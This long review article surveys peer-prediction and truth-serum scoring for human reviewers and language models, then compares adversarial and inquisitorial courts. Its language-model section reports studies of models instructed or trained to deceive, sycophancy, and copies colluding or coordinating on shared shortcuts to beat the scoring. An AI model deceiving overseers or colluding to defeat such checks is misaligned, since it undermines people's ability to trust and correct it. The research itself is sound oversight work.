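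In the field, people may also have a personal interest in the result. Miller and colleagues had argued that a large enough payment for honesty could outweigh that interest. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) tested payments for truthful reports with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in the Indian city of Amravati. The owners met in groups of about five neighbours and ranked one another on measures such as profits, income and how much each would gain from a $100 grant. The researchers gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners and used surveys to check the rankings.

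The neighbours knew a great deal about which owners would profit most from a grant. The average grant raised monthly profits by about 9.5 per cent of its value, but by an estimated 24 to 30 per cent for owners whom their neighbours ranked in the top third. When people believed that their rankings would decide who got a grant, the correlation between rankings and outcomes fell by about a third, because they favoured themselves, their relatives and their friends. Paying some participants under the version of the truth serum that Witkowski and Parkes designed for small groups made reports about other people substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and close friends, but did little for people's reports about themselves. The study compared paying with not paying, so it doesn't separate the effect of the formula from the general effect of offering money for the truth.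 It does show that payments can help when people have both useful knowledge and a reason to misreport it.

Other applications have had modest success. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) found that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on an online opinion platform and could handle questions that the markets could not. Lehmann also describes a related mechanism that produced small but significant improvements in data quality when students graded one another and when online workers reported on themselves. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, he concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. He blames this largely on the mechanisms' complexity, since an incentive can't guide people who don't understand it.

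### Collusion, effort and cheap signals

Reviewers may agree beforehand on what to say. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns and occasionally sending an outside expert to examine the product. They also show how to make payments sum to zero by having each reviewer fund another's score, so that a group cannot take extra money from the organiser. However, reviewers can still avoid the work of testing the product by agreeing to always say "good". Random pairing stops two friends from helping each other, but it has no effect if everyone gives the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is a better defence because it pays nothing to a group whose members always give the same answer.

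Paying people enough to make an effort is expensive. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all the scores by a constant, which leaves honesty optimal and makes it more worthwhile to look before answering. In the kettle example, someone who hasn't tried the kettle does best to say "good", for an expected score of −0.656. Trying it and answering honestly raises this only to −0.632. If trying it takes ten cents' worth of effort, the shop has to pay more than $4.15 a point. If the shop also adds enough to each payment that nobody ends up owing money, an honest review costs about $2.50 on average, with payments ranging from zero to about $3.74.

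Such large swings make it hard to learn from experience that honest reports score higher on average. Comparing answers across tasks doesn't eliminate the problem. If each comparison is independent, someone who reviews 100 shared kettles honestly will average 8 points, but will finish below zero more than one time in ten. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX, and found that scores varied less under correlated agreement. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging scores over several peers.

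People who dislike risk may also lie if lying makes their payment more certain. One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of a fixed prize. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty gives people a better chance of reaching any given score, so that honesty is the better choice whatever their attitude to risk.

The most serious difficulty is that reviewers can base their reports on a shared signal that is easier to observe than quality. Suppose half the kettles come in red boxes, and the colour has nothing to do with quality. If Maria and Tom say "good" about every kettle in a red box and "bad" about the rest, they agree on every shared kettle and on half of the unrelated ones. They average 0.5 points, more than six times what honest reviewers earn, without testing any kettles. Measuring mutual information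 would not help, because each person's reports perfectly predict the other's even though they are unrelated to quality. The proofs that no equilibrium pays more than honesty assume that reviewers have nothing to coordinate on except their experience of the product. People might not need to conspire. Students who grade essays could each notice that length is easier to judge than argument, and expect the others to notice it too.

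An organiser who knows about the boxes can choose the unrelated kettles from boxes of the same colour. Reviewers who go by colour then agree in both comparisons and score zero again. Miller and colleagues similarly suggest asking restaurant reviewers separately about food, decor and service, so that nothing else a reviewer notices helps to predict what others will say. Both remedies require the organiser to think of the shortcut first, which is feasible for box colour but much harder if the reviewers understand the product better than the organiser does.

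Another response is to compare people with peers who are unlikely to take the shortcut. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, 1,284 people made forecasts. Some of them learned that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate group with an excellent record, whose own pay depended on the real outcomes. They were almost as accurate as people who were themselves paid on the real outcomes, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. This method is still a form of output agreement, with better peers, and it has the same weakness as in the lynx example. An expert who knows something the reference group doesn't may earn more by leaving it out of the forecast.

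That suggests checking some answers directly where possible. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still works when the organiser may not learn the truth, or even learns it only rarely. A shop that can afford to have a laboratory test one kettle in 50, chosen at random after the reviews come in, could pay reviewers only for forecasts of those test results and make the payments 50 times as large. Reviewers who care only about their average earnings would then do best by being honest, whatever the others did, and would gain nothing by using the colour of the box. But the shop would need a laboratory it could trust.

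## Testing truth serums and peer prediction on language models

A language model has no use for money, but developers can apply a payment rule to it by using the score the rule gives each answer as a reward in training. This makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model doesn't have to understand the rule, which removes one of the main obstacles with human respondents. If nobody trains the model on the score, the score creates no incentive for it to change its answers and can only help an organiser compare them.

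Prelec's assumption of a common prior is also easier to defend, because copies of one model start with the same beliefs. But different models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so it is harder to assume that their reports are independent once the state of the world is known. Copies of one model may even coordinate without communicating. If one copy tends to tell a certain lie, the others probably will too, and pairing them at random doesn't prevent this.

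### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

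Voting doesn't remove mistakes of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed the same question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting gave no way to identify which one. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy across five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer.

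Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Anthropic's Sonnet. All three further answers from the same model repeated the error in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases.

Agreement is still useful when models make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, a vote among independently trained models can choose answers better than a model trained to grade each reasoning step, and that this advantage depends on how much the models' errors differ.

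A peer prediction score exposes a mistake that everyone makes no better than a vote does, because a shared misconception makes one report a good predictor of another. The truth serum had the same problem with the surgeons who learned from the same mistaken textbook. But a peer prediction score might still discourage a model from giving an answer that it knows enough to recognise as false.

### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

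In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried to achieve this with a version of peer prediction for language models. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce it by asking how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn to the obvious three. People who know this can guess that most others will say three, while people who say three are unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. Someone who can't solve the puzzle could therefore identify the better informed of two people, Alice and Bob, by asking each to predict the other's answer.

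This test assumes that Alice and Bob are honest and that they reason correctly from the same prior. According to the slides, scalable oversight would probably have to work without either assumption. If Alice and Bob earn points for predicting each other and for being hard to predict, Alice can predict Bob honestly but answer the puzzle at random.

A better version asks Alice and Bob only for answers and leaves the predictions to a third party, Carol. She estimates the probability of Bob's answer twice, first without seeing Alice's answer and then after reading it. Alice's score is

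ln P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer).

If Carol gives Bob's answer a 20 per cent chance at first and 60 per cent after reading Alice's explanation, Alice scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If Alice's answer is misleading and lowers the estimate to 10 per cent, she scores −0.69. Alice and Bob then swap roles. In larger groups, each model's final score is its average score over all the others.

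In the experiments, Alice and Bob are language models, and Carol is another model, called the expert, which may have much less knowledge than either. Software gives the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, followed by a new question with Alice's answer. It records the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of Bob's answer, then repeats the process with Alice's answers left out. Bob's text includes his reasoning and conclusion, so the method also works for answers that are too long and varied for a vote.

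Qiu and colleagues adapted this scheme from a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu, and their first theorem closely follows one of Schoenebeck and Yu's results. If all participants have the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. As in Kong and Schoenebeck's framework, an honest model's expected score is the mutual information between its answers and the others'.

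The second theorem, which is new, allows different priors, provided that they come from the same population and the differences between them are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. If a question has four options and everyone always gives each at least a 1 per cent chance, the formula can require about 7,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that nobody gains more than 0.1 points by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem can hardly explain its success.

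The slides describe two further problems. If Alice knows something that nobody else does, reporting it won't help Carol predict Bob, so Alice earns nothing for it. Alice, Bob and Carol might also collude. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group for both problems, but call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Small experts and large deceivers

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Qiu and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To undo the damage, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and had an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters score the answers. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. The questions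 came from 85 subjects, and the scoring never used the correct answers.

This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than having a model grade the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small expert, but three of the four copies were answering honestly, so the answers being scored usually included good ones. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every available model had learned to deceive.

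Other experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish an honest version of a model from one told to give false but convincing answers. The scores did this better when the participants were larger relative to the expert. A model acting as a judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues found a similar trend with a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, without being told to deceive.

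A weaker expert is harder to fool, which seems odd. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can predict Bob's answer largely by solving the problem itself, so Alice's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on Alice, so an honest answer helps it more, and a misleading one does more harm to its prediction and to Alice's score.

The advantage of small experts was uneven, however. When the participants were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, a 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored the honest version higher on 78.5 per cent of questions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so on only 44.3 per cent, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so on 74.1 per cent.

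Scores were less useful for finding correct answers than for detecting planted deception. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so with the larger expert wrong answers tended to score higher. When a 7-billion-parameter judge graded the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. An organiser with a strong judge they can trust would therefore do better to have it grade the answers. Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

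The scores also depended on how many of the models were deceptive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly divided, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a model that lies alone but not collusion.

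### The truth serum against a simple vote

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu's paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports a less encouraging result. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and all of the several truth serum versions tested, including the surprisingly popular rule, were about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. The difference was statistically significant, and a smaller test with 150 questions from general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

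Liu gives three reasons. The models share training data, which breaks the independence assumption. They are not strategic agents whom a payment could influence. Their stated confidence is also generated text, which may not reflect a consistent set of beliefs. The serum did reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 21 to 32 per cent compared with the vote. It pulled extreme confidence towards the middle, which made the models less overconfident but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Liu therefore recommends using voting to choose a verdict and the serum to estimate how much to trust it.

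Both results can be true because the two studies used the scores for different purposes. Qiu and colleagues planted liars and tested whether the scores could detect them, and they also trained a model on the scores. Liu's models were not told to lie or trained on the serum, so the serum had no dishonesty to correct. It could beat the vote only by finding cases where the majority was wrong, as in the Philadelphia example. Models that learned from the same text may seldom disagree in ways that reveal such cases. The two methods also get their predictions differently. Qiu and colleagues measure the probability that an expert model assigns to an answer, so they don't have to trust the model's stated confidence.

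The two studies agree more closely about correctness. Qiu and colleagues' scores were also only weakly related to it, and with large experts the relationship was negative.

### The truth serum as a training reward

Training might make models behave more like strategic agents if they are not already. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* tests this on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with what the user seems to believe. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model true-or-false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion. They sampled 64 responses to each question, with an answer and a forecast of how many people would say "true" in every response. The truth serum calculated the reward for each response from the other responses.

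The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23 per cent of test questions before training and 4 per cent afterwards. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent, although the training never used the correct answers. These figures come from one training run and 100 test questions.

The researchers also proved that, in a large group, copies can't raise their information scores above the honest level by agreeing on a common way of answering. If all 64 responses give the same answer and confidently predict it, every reward is zero. Training then has no differences in reward to learn from, so a model that reaches this state stays there. Two runs collapsed in this way, with the model giving the same answer to every question. A model that always says "true" never changes its answer to please a user, so it would have looked like a success if sycophancy were the only measure.

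It is unclear how much of the improvement the serum's theory explains. Rewarding only the forecasts worked almost as well as using the full score, which the researchers had not expected. Witkowski and Parkes's version for small groups has a stronger guarantee of honesty but did not reduce sycophancy, while another mechanism with a weaker guarantee did. That mechanism gives a larger reward for matching a peer on a rare answer, and the researchers suspect that this explains the mechanism's success.

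The benefit also depended on the model, and three of the five tested changed little on the true-or-false questions. For the model that improved most, ordinary training on correct answers did about as well with roughly an eightieth of the computation. The serum is therefore attractive mainly where correct answers are scarce, which is also where it is hard to check whether the model's beliefs are right. The researchers note that the reward would preserve any errors in those beliefs.

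### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used models to check one another's verdicts. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, each label every answer correct or incorrect. The generator earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of the discriminators, but a multi-task peer prediction mechanism by Kong determines the discriminators' rewards.

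Suppose two discriminators judge eight answers, which the mechanism divides into two sets of four. For each set, it makes a two-by-two table that counts how often both said "correct", how often both said "incorrect", and how often they disagreed in each direction. It then calculates the table's determinant, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. If the discriminators agree that two answers in each set are correct and two are incorrect, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. The reward is the product of the two determinants, which is 16. If one discriminator labels everything "correct", both determinants are zero and so is the reward.

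Chen and colleagues prove that no strategy does better for a discriminator than honest reporting, whatever the other discriminators do. As in other multi-task methods, a discriminator that reverses all its labels can do just as well. The proof assumes that all questions come from the same distribution and that the discriminators' judgments are independent once the correct verdict is known.

Chen and colleagues consider the second assumption natural because the discriminators run separately, but that doesn't make their mistakes independent. In these experiments, one of the three discriminators was the same Qwen model as the generator, and another was a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They could easily have shared a misconception, and the determinant would have rewarded them for it.

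After each round, the method shifts a discriminator's probabilities towards the labels that earn more, without changing the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues prove that if these shifts shrink at a suitable rate, the discriminators converge on the honest equilibrium. The proof assumes that they start close to honesty, in a region where the reward has a convenient mathematical shape, so it provides little evidence about models that begin by deceiving.

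The method did well on most benchmarks. On difficult school science questions, the discriminators' majority vote was 87.0 per cent accurate, compared with 78.0 for the best alternative. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, it scored 70.7 against 60.0. It also came first on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, but its 22.5 per cent accuracy was below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

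Some of the gains are too large to come from honesty alone, because rewarding a model for reporting its own judgment doesn't give it new knowledge. One discriminator's accuracy on the school science questions rose from 57 to 86 per cent. Chen and colleagues say the models learn to follow reliable signals from their peers. Following peers helps when they are right, but it would also spread a mistake that most of them shared.

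### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also score answers by how well they predict one another, though they use only one model. The model labels a large set of claims, for example as true or false, and the score for the whole set is

Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled claims),

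where *x*<sub>i</sub> is a claim and *y*<sub>i</sub> its label. The score is high if the model can infer each label from the rest. For instance, if "honesty is more harmless than lying" has the label "true", it is easier to predict the same label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". A search program starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. The model then trains on the finished labels.

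Labelling every claim "true" also makes each label easy to predict, just as reviewers who always say "good" always agree. Qiu and colleagues avoid rewarding this by subtracting how predictable an answer was beforehand, so a group that always gives the same answer scores zero. Wen and colleagues instead add rules of logic, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. When they removed the rules, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on a test of which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, but rarely did so on a test about common misconceptions.

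With the rules in place, a model trained on its own labels was 90.9 per cent accurate on the test of misconceptions, compared with 92.0 per cent for one trained on the correct labels. On the test of helpful and harmless replies, a model trained on its own labels was 68.0 per cent accurate, compared with 65.5 per cent for one trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

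The method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. It could also find a prominent concept that nobody wanted. Critics had raised this objection to an earlier method by Burns and others, which searched a model for knowledge using logical consistency alone, because many features besides truth are consistent. Reviewers exploit the same weakness in peer prediction when they judge kettles by the colour of the box. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses this problem, but a model could find labels based on some other familiar distinction just as easy to predict.

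The methods use similar scores but address different problems. Peer prediction gives separate participants a reason to be honest. In Wen and colleagues' method, a single model produces all the labels and receives no reward for them during the search. This can bring out what the model has learned, but it offers no particular protection against a model that strategically gives false answers.

Wen and colleagues don't cite Prelec, Miller or any other work on peer prediction, and they present the method of Burns and others as a leading predecessor. They plausibly rediscovered the idea, though the missing citations can't prove it. Qiu and colleagues noticed the resemblance and list the connection between the two methods as future work. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) instead groups Wen and colleagues' method with debate, as ways of finding answers that are likely to be true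 together, according to a model.

Even when labels need no human judgment, Wen and colleagues expect people to write the principles an assistant should follow. People would also have to check that the model interprets those principles as intended, for which Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight.

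## How courts use opposing parties to find facts

A court can let a witness be questioned by an opponent who has a strong incentive to prove the witness wrong. Peer prediction only compares people's reports with one another, so no one has to defend what they said.

England and the United States use adversarial procedure, in which each party gathers evidence for its side and its lawyers question the witnesses. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* describes the tribunal, ideally a judge and jury, as relatively passive. The tribunal decides on the evidence the parties choose to present. In inquisitorial procedure, which prevails in continental Europe, the judge directs the search for evidence, does most of the questioning and decides the case.

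Real court systems mix adversarial and inquisitorial methods. In a 1977 review of research, Diamond and Zeisel pointed out that European lawyers also oppose each other and suggest most of the evidence. There, the judge questions each witness first, and the lawyers can then add questions. In some hybrid systems that Fluet and Lanzi (2021) mention, the parties go first and the judge follows. American judges also rule on what evidence to admit, and some question witnesses themselves. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) think the label "inquisitorial" hides the real differences, which include how much the parties do before the trial and how involved the judge is.

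### Tools for a judge who knows less

Suppose a bridge collapses and kills a driver, and the driver's family sues the firm that built it. The firm's engineer blames a flood, and the family's engineer blames cheap steel. The jurors know nothing about steel, and only the firm knows what its inspectors found.

Discovery lets the family's lawyers demand to see the firm's inspection reports before the trial. Another encyclopedia entry, *Discovery*, explains that this prevents "trial by ambush" and helps the parties to settle, because each can see the strengths and weaknesses of the case. Discovery also makes the contest more useful to the jury, since the family's engineer can't rebut a report that nobody on the family's side has read.

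Cross-examination lets each side question the other's witnesses. The family's lawyer can ask the firm's engineer whether he visited the site, what the firm is paying him and why he blamed the steel in an earlier report. According to *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*, such questions should expose inconsistencies, biases and cases where a witness had little opportunity to observe. Jurors who don't understand metallurgy can still notice that an engineer has contradicted himself, much as the patient considering eye surgery could check a list of Reddit posts without understanding surgery.

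The burden of proof determines who wins if the jurors still can't decide. A court has to resolve the case, whereas scientists can leave a question open until they have better data. In an ordinary civil case, the family must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If the jurors find the two engineers equally convincing, the firm wins.

Rules of evidence keep some material from the jury. American federal courts generally admit evidence if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable. But Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. The judge might exclude photographs of the driver's body, which would make jurors angry at the firm without helping them decide why the bridge fell. Courts also exclude much hearsay, meaning statements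 that people made outside court, partly because the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine someone who isn't there.

### Accuracy is only one aim

Criminal courts accept more mistaken acquittals to avoid mistaken convictions, even if that means more mistakes overall. Suppose a court considers convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If the probability of guilt is *p*, a conviction has an expected harm of 9(1 − *p*) and an acquittal has an expected harm of *p*, so convicting is better only when *p* is above 0.9. A court that wanted the fewest errors would convict whenever *p* was above 0.5. Courts put no number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but the standard reflects the same kind of trade-off.

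Other rules protect rights and relationships even when this makes the truth harder to find. A client's confession to a lawyer could be the best evidence in the case, but courts usually can't make the lawyer reveal it, because people need to speak freely to their lawyers. Time limits on lawsuits end some disputes that a court could still have decided correctly. Fairness requires a court to hear both sides even when the judge expects to learn nothing from one of them.

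The parties and the public also have to accept the result. Sevier (2014) argues in *Redesigning the Science Court* that people support a court if they believe it decides accurately and gives them a voice in the proceedings. A losing party who felt heard may accept a wrong verdict, so the long survival of adversarial courts is weak evidence that they are good at finding facts. Courts can also seldom check their verdicts against ground truth, so researchers compared the two procedures in the laboratory.

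### Law students with facts to buy

Defenders of adversarial procedure say that partisan lawyers search harder for evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students, who played lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

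Each student had five chances to buy facts, using points that they believed affected their pay. Each new fact took more points than the last. The students then chose which facts to send to the judge. Half of them represented a client and expected to earn more if that client won. The other half had to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. Lind and colleagues also told the students which role their opponent had, and arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts each student found to favour that student's side.

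Partisan students searched harder than neutral students when most of the facts were against them. With 25 per cent of the facts in their favour, they bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. The two groups did not differ significantly when the facts were balanced or favourable to the partisans.

Partisans then sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly the mixture they had found. Lind and colleagues paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers. The table shows the approximate share of facts that favoured one client. Where only one lawyer was partisan, the share is for that lawyer's client.

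| Lawyers | 25% favourable when found | 50% favourable when found | 75% favourable when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two neutral | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Two partisans corrected each other's bias when the evidence was balanced. When it wasn't, they made the weaker case look stronger than it was, because the side with that case had bought more facts and sent on the helpful ones. Evidence that ran three to one against a client reached the judge at less than two to one. Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit, since the first facts a lawyer finds may happen to be misleading. But if those facts are representative, the judge never sees how strong the better case is. Opposition also didn't give the judge more facts, as every kind of pair sent between 18 and 20 different ones on average, with no reliable difference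 between them.

This experiment measured the evidence and not the verdict, so it can't show which system would have led to more correct decisions. Lind and colleagues also assembled the pairs afterwards, because the opponent a student had been told about was not always there. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would behave like the losing students. A busy public defender with a weak case might spend the time on a more promising one or try for a plea bargain.

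One result suggests that partisans can become slightly more forthcoming when their opponent is also partisan. On a scale from zero (an unbiased selection) to one (the most biased possible), partisans scored about 0.95 against a neutral opponent and 0.85 against another partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that students facing another partisan misread some unfavourable facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel suggested instead that the students expected a partisan opponent to bring out the damaging facts anyway and preferred to mention them first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but only the second would give a judge a reason to want opponents who know each other's weak points.

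### Bias, fairness and hidden facts

Thibaut and Walker collected this experiment and others in *Procedural Justice* (1975), the book Diamond and Zeisel reviewed. In another of the experiments, people had to decide whether an action had been lawful. Half of them first heard about similar cases, most of which had turned out to be unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 short facts, 25 for each side. Some heard all 50 from one person, and others heard each side's facts from a different person.

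The earlier cases prejudiced both groups, but had less effect on those who heard two opposing presenters. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear from someone they know to be partisan, and are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. Whoever spoke last also had more influence, so a judge who hears two advocates may still be biased by the order in which they speak.

Other experiments in the book tested which procedure people considered fair. Students were put through a mock trial for business espionage, some believing they were guilty and others that they were innocent. Both they and the observers preferred the adversarial version. So did people who didn't yet know which side they would be on, and students in France and Germany, whose own courts are not adversarial. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably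 prefer adversarial procedure, whatever they are used to at home. A second lawyer in the case, a lawyer on their side and the freedom to choose that lawyer each added about equally to the satisfaction of the people on trial, while only the second lawyer made a difference to observers.

Diamond and Zeisel's main objection was that Thibaut and Walker had compared adversarial procedure with a caricature of inquisitorial procedure. In some of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, the inquisitorial judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and stopped when he thought he knew enough. No European court works like that. So although the experiments might show that two presenters are better than one, they don't establish that American courts are better than German ones.

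In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek published an experiment that measured whether the truth came out. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a fact that would show it. The other, "Mr. Right", deserved to win. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled all the evidence and a referee listened in silence before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the whole inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

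Which procedure worked better depended on what Mr. Right knew. If only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and produced more accurate decisions. If Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial version did better on both measures. A likely reason is that an opponent with a clue knows what to ask, while an opponent without one has no advantage over a curious referee. In the bridge case, the opponent gets the clue through discovery.

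Block and Parker later examined the trials in which the decisive fact had stayed hidden. In these trials, inquisitorial referees were still more accurate than adversarial ones, who were more inclined to split the disputed sum equally. Both procedures were again more extreme than any real court's, since the referee did either everything or nothing. Even so, the experiment shows that in any contest before an uninformed judge, it matters how much each opponent knows about what the other is hiding.

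### Unequal lawyers and partisan experts

A rich firm can hire better lawyers than a driver's family and investigate for longer. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds in a theoretical model that adversarial procedure can achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party's wealth limits what it can investigate, so the actual results may be very unequal. Under inquisitorial procedure, the state controls spending on the investigation. Defenders of adversarial procedure can propose paying for poorer people's lawyers, but this helps only if those lawyers have enough time for each case.

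Partisans also leave things out, as the law students did. The other side is supposed to supply whatever is missing. That worked in the balanced cases and partly failed in the uneven ones, and in Block and colleagues' experiment it depended on the clue. A judge who investigates alone has no stake in the result but knows less than the parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) weighs these advantages in a formal model of competing advocates and finds that neither system is better in every case.

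Expert witnesses cause more trouble, because a party can choose among them. *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* points out that a party who dislikes one expert's opinion can consult another, usually without the opponent or the jury ever hearing about the first. Suppose only one engineer in five honestly believes that the flood destroyed the bridge. If the firm consults five engineers whose opinions are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one who agrees with it. With ten, the chance is 89 per cent. The jury then hears one engineer on each side and may conclude that the profession is evenly divided.

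Cross-examination can fail to expose a weak expert because experts usually know far more about their subject than the lawyers who question them. Sevier describes the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died suddenly. Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, testified that the odds of two natural deaths like these in one family were 1 in 73 million. He had squared the odds of a single death, 1 in 8,543, which is correct only if the deaths are independent. But a genetic or environmental cause could easily affect two children in the same home. According to Sevier, the jurors, lawyers, trial judge and several appeal judges all missed the mistake at first. Clark spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction. Having an opponent with every reason to attack the figure did not help until somebody recognised what was wrong with it.

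One remedy is for the court to appoint its own expert. The Christian Science Monitor's *When trial judges need a science teacher* reports the objection that no expert is neutral, since anyone who knows the health effects of silicone gel is already testifying for one side. Some lawyers also suspect that organised science is biased against people who claim a product injured them. Neither party would pressure a court-appointed expert to slant the evidence, but a judge who trusted that expert would be no better able to detect an honest mistake like Meadow's.

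### The science court

Governments have a similar problem when they must decide about nuclear reactors or chemicals before scientists agree. Arthur Kantrowitz proposed one solution in 1967, an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). It would separate scientific questions from political and moral ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish its findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination between the opposing sides and a permanent group of scientific judges.

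Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls publishing a proposal in 1973 for opposing experts to argue before technical judges, and learning only afterwards that Kantrowitz had been first. He concedes that his version was not importantly different. Mazur's judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not whether the electricity justified those cancers. Since the two men came up with this kind of court independently, the idea seems easy to think of.

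President Ford's administration set up a task force that included both men. Its interim report, *Science Court Experiment* (1976), describes a public hearing, run by a disinterested referee, in which scientists on opposing sides would argue before a panel of scientist judges. The judges would come from neighbouring fields, so they could follow the argument without already having taken a side. The advocates would first list the facts both sides accepted, and the hearing would deal with the claims still in dispute. The court would then publish the unchallenged statements and the judges' opinions on the challenged ones.

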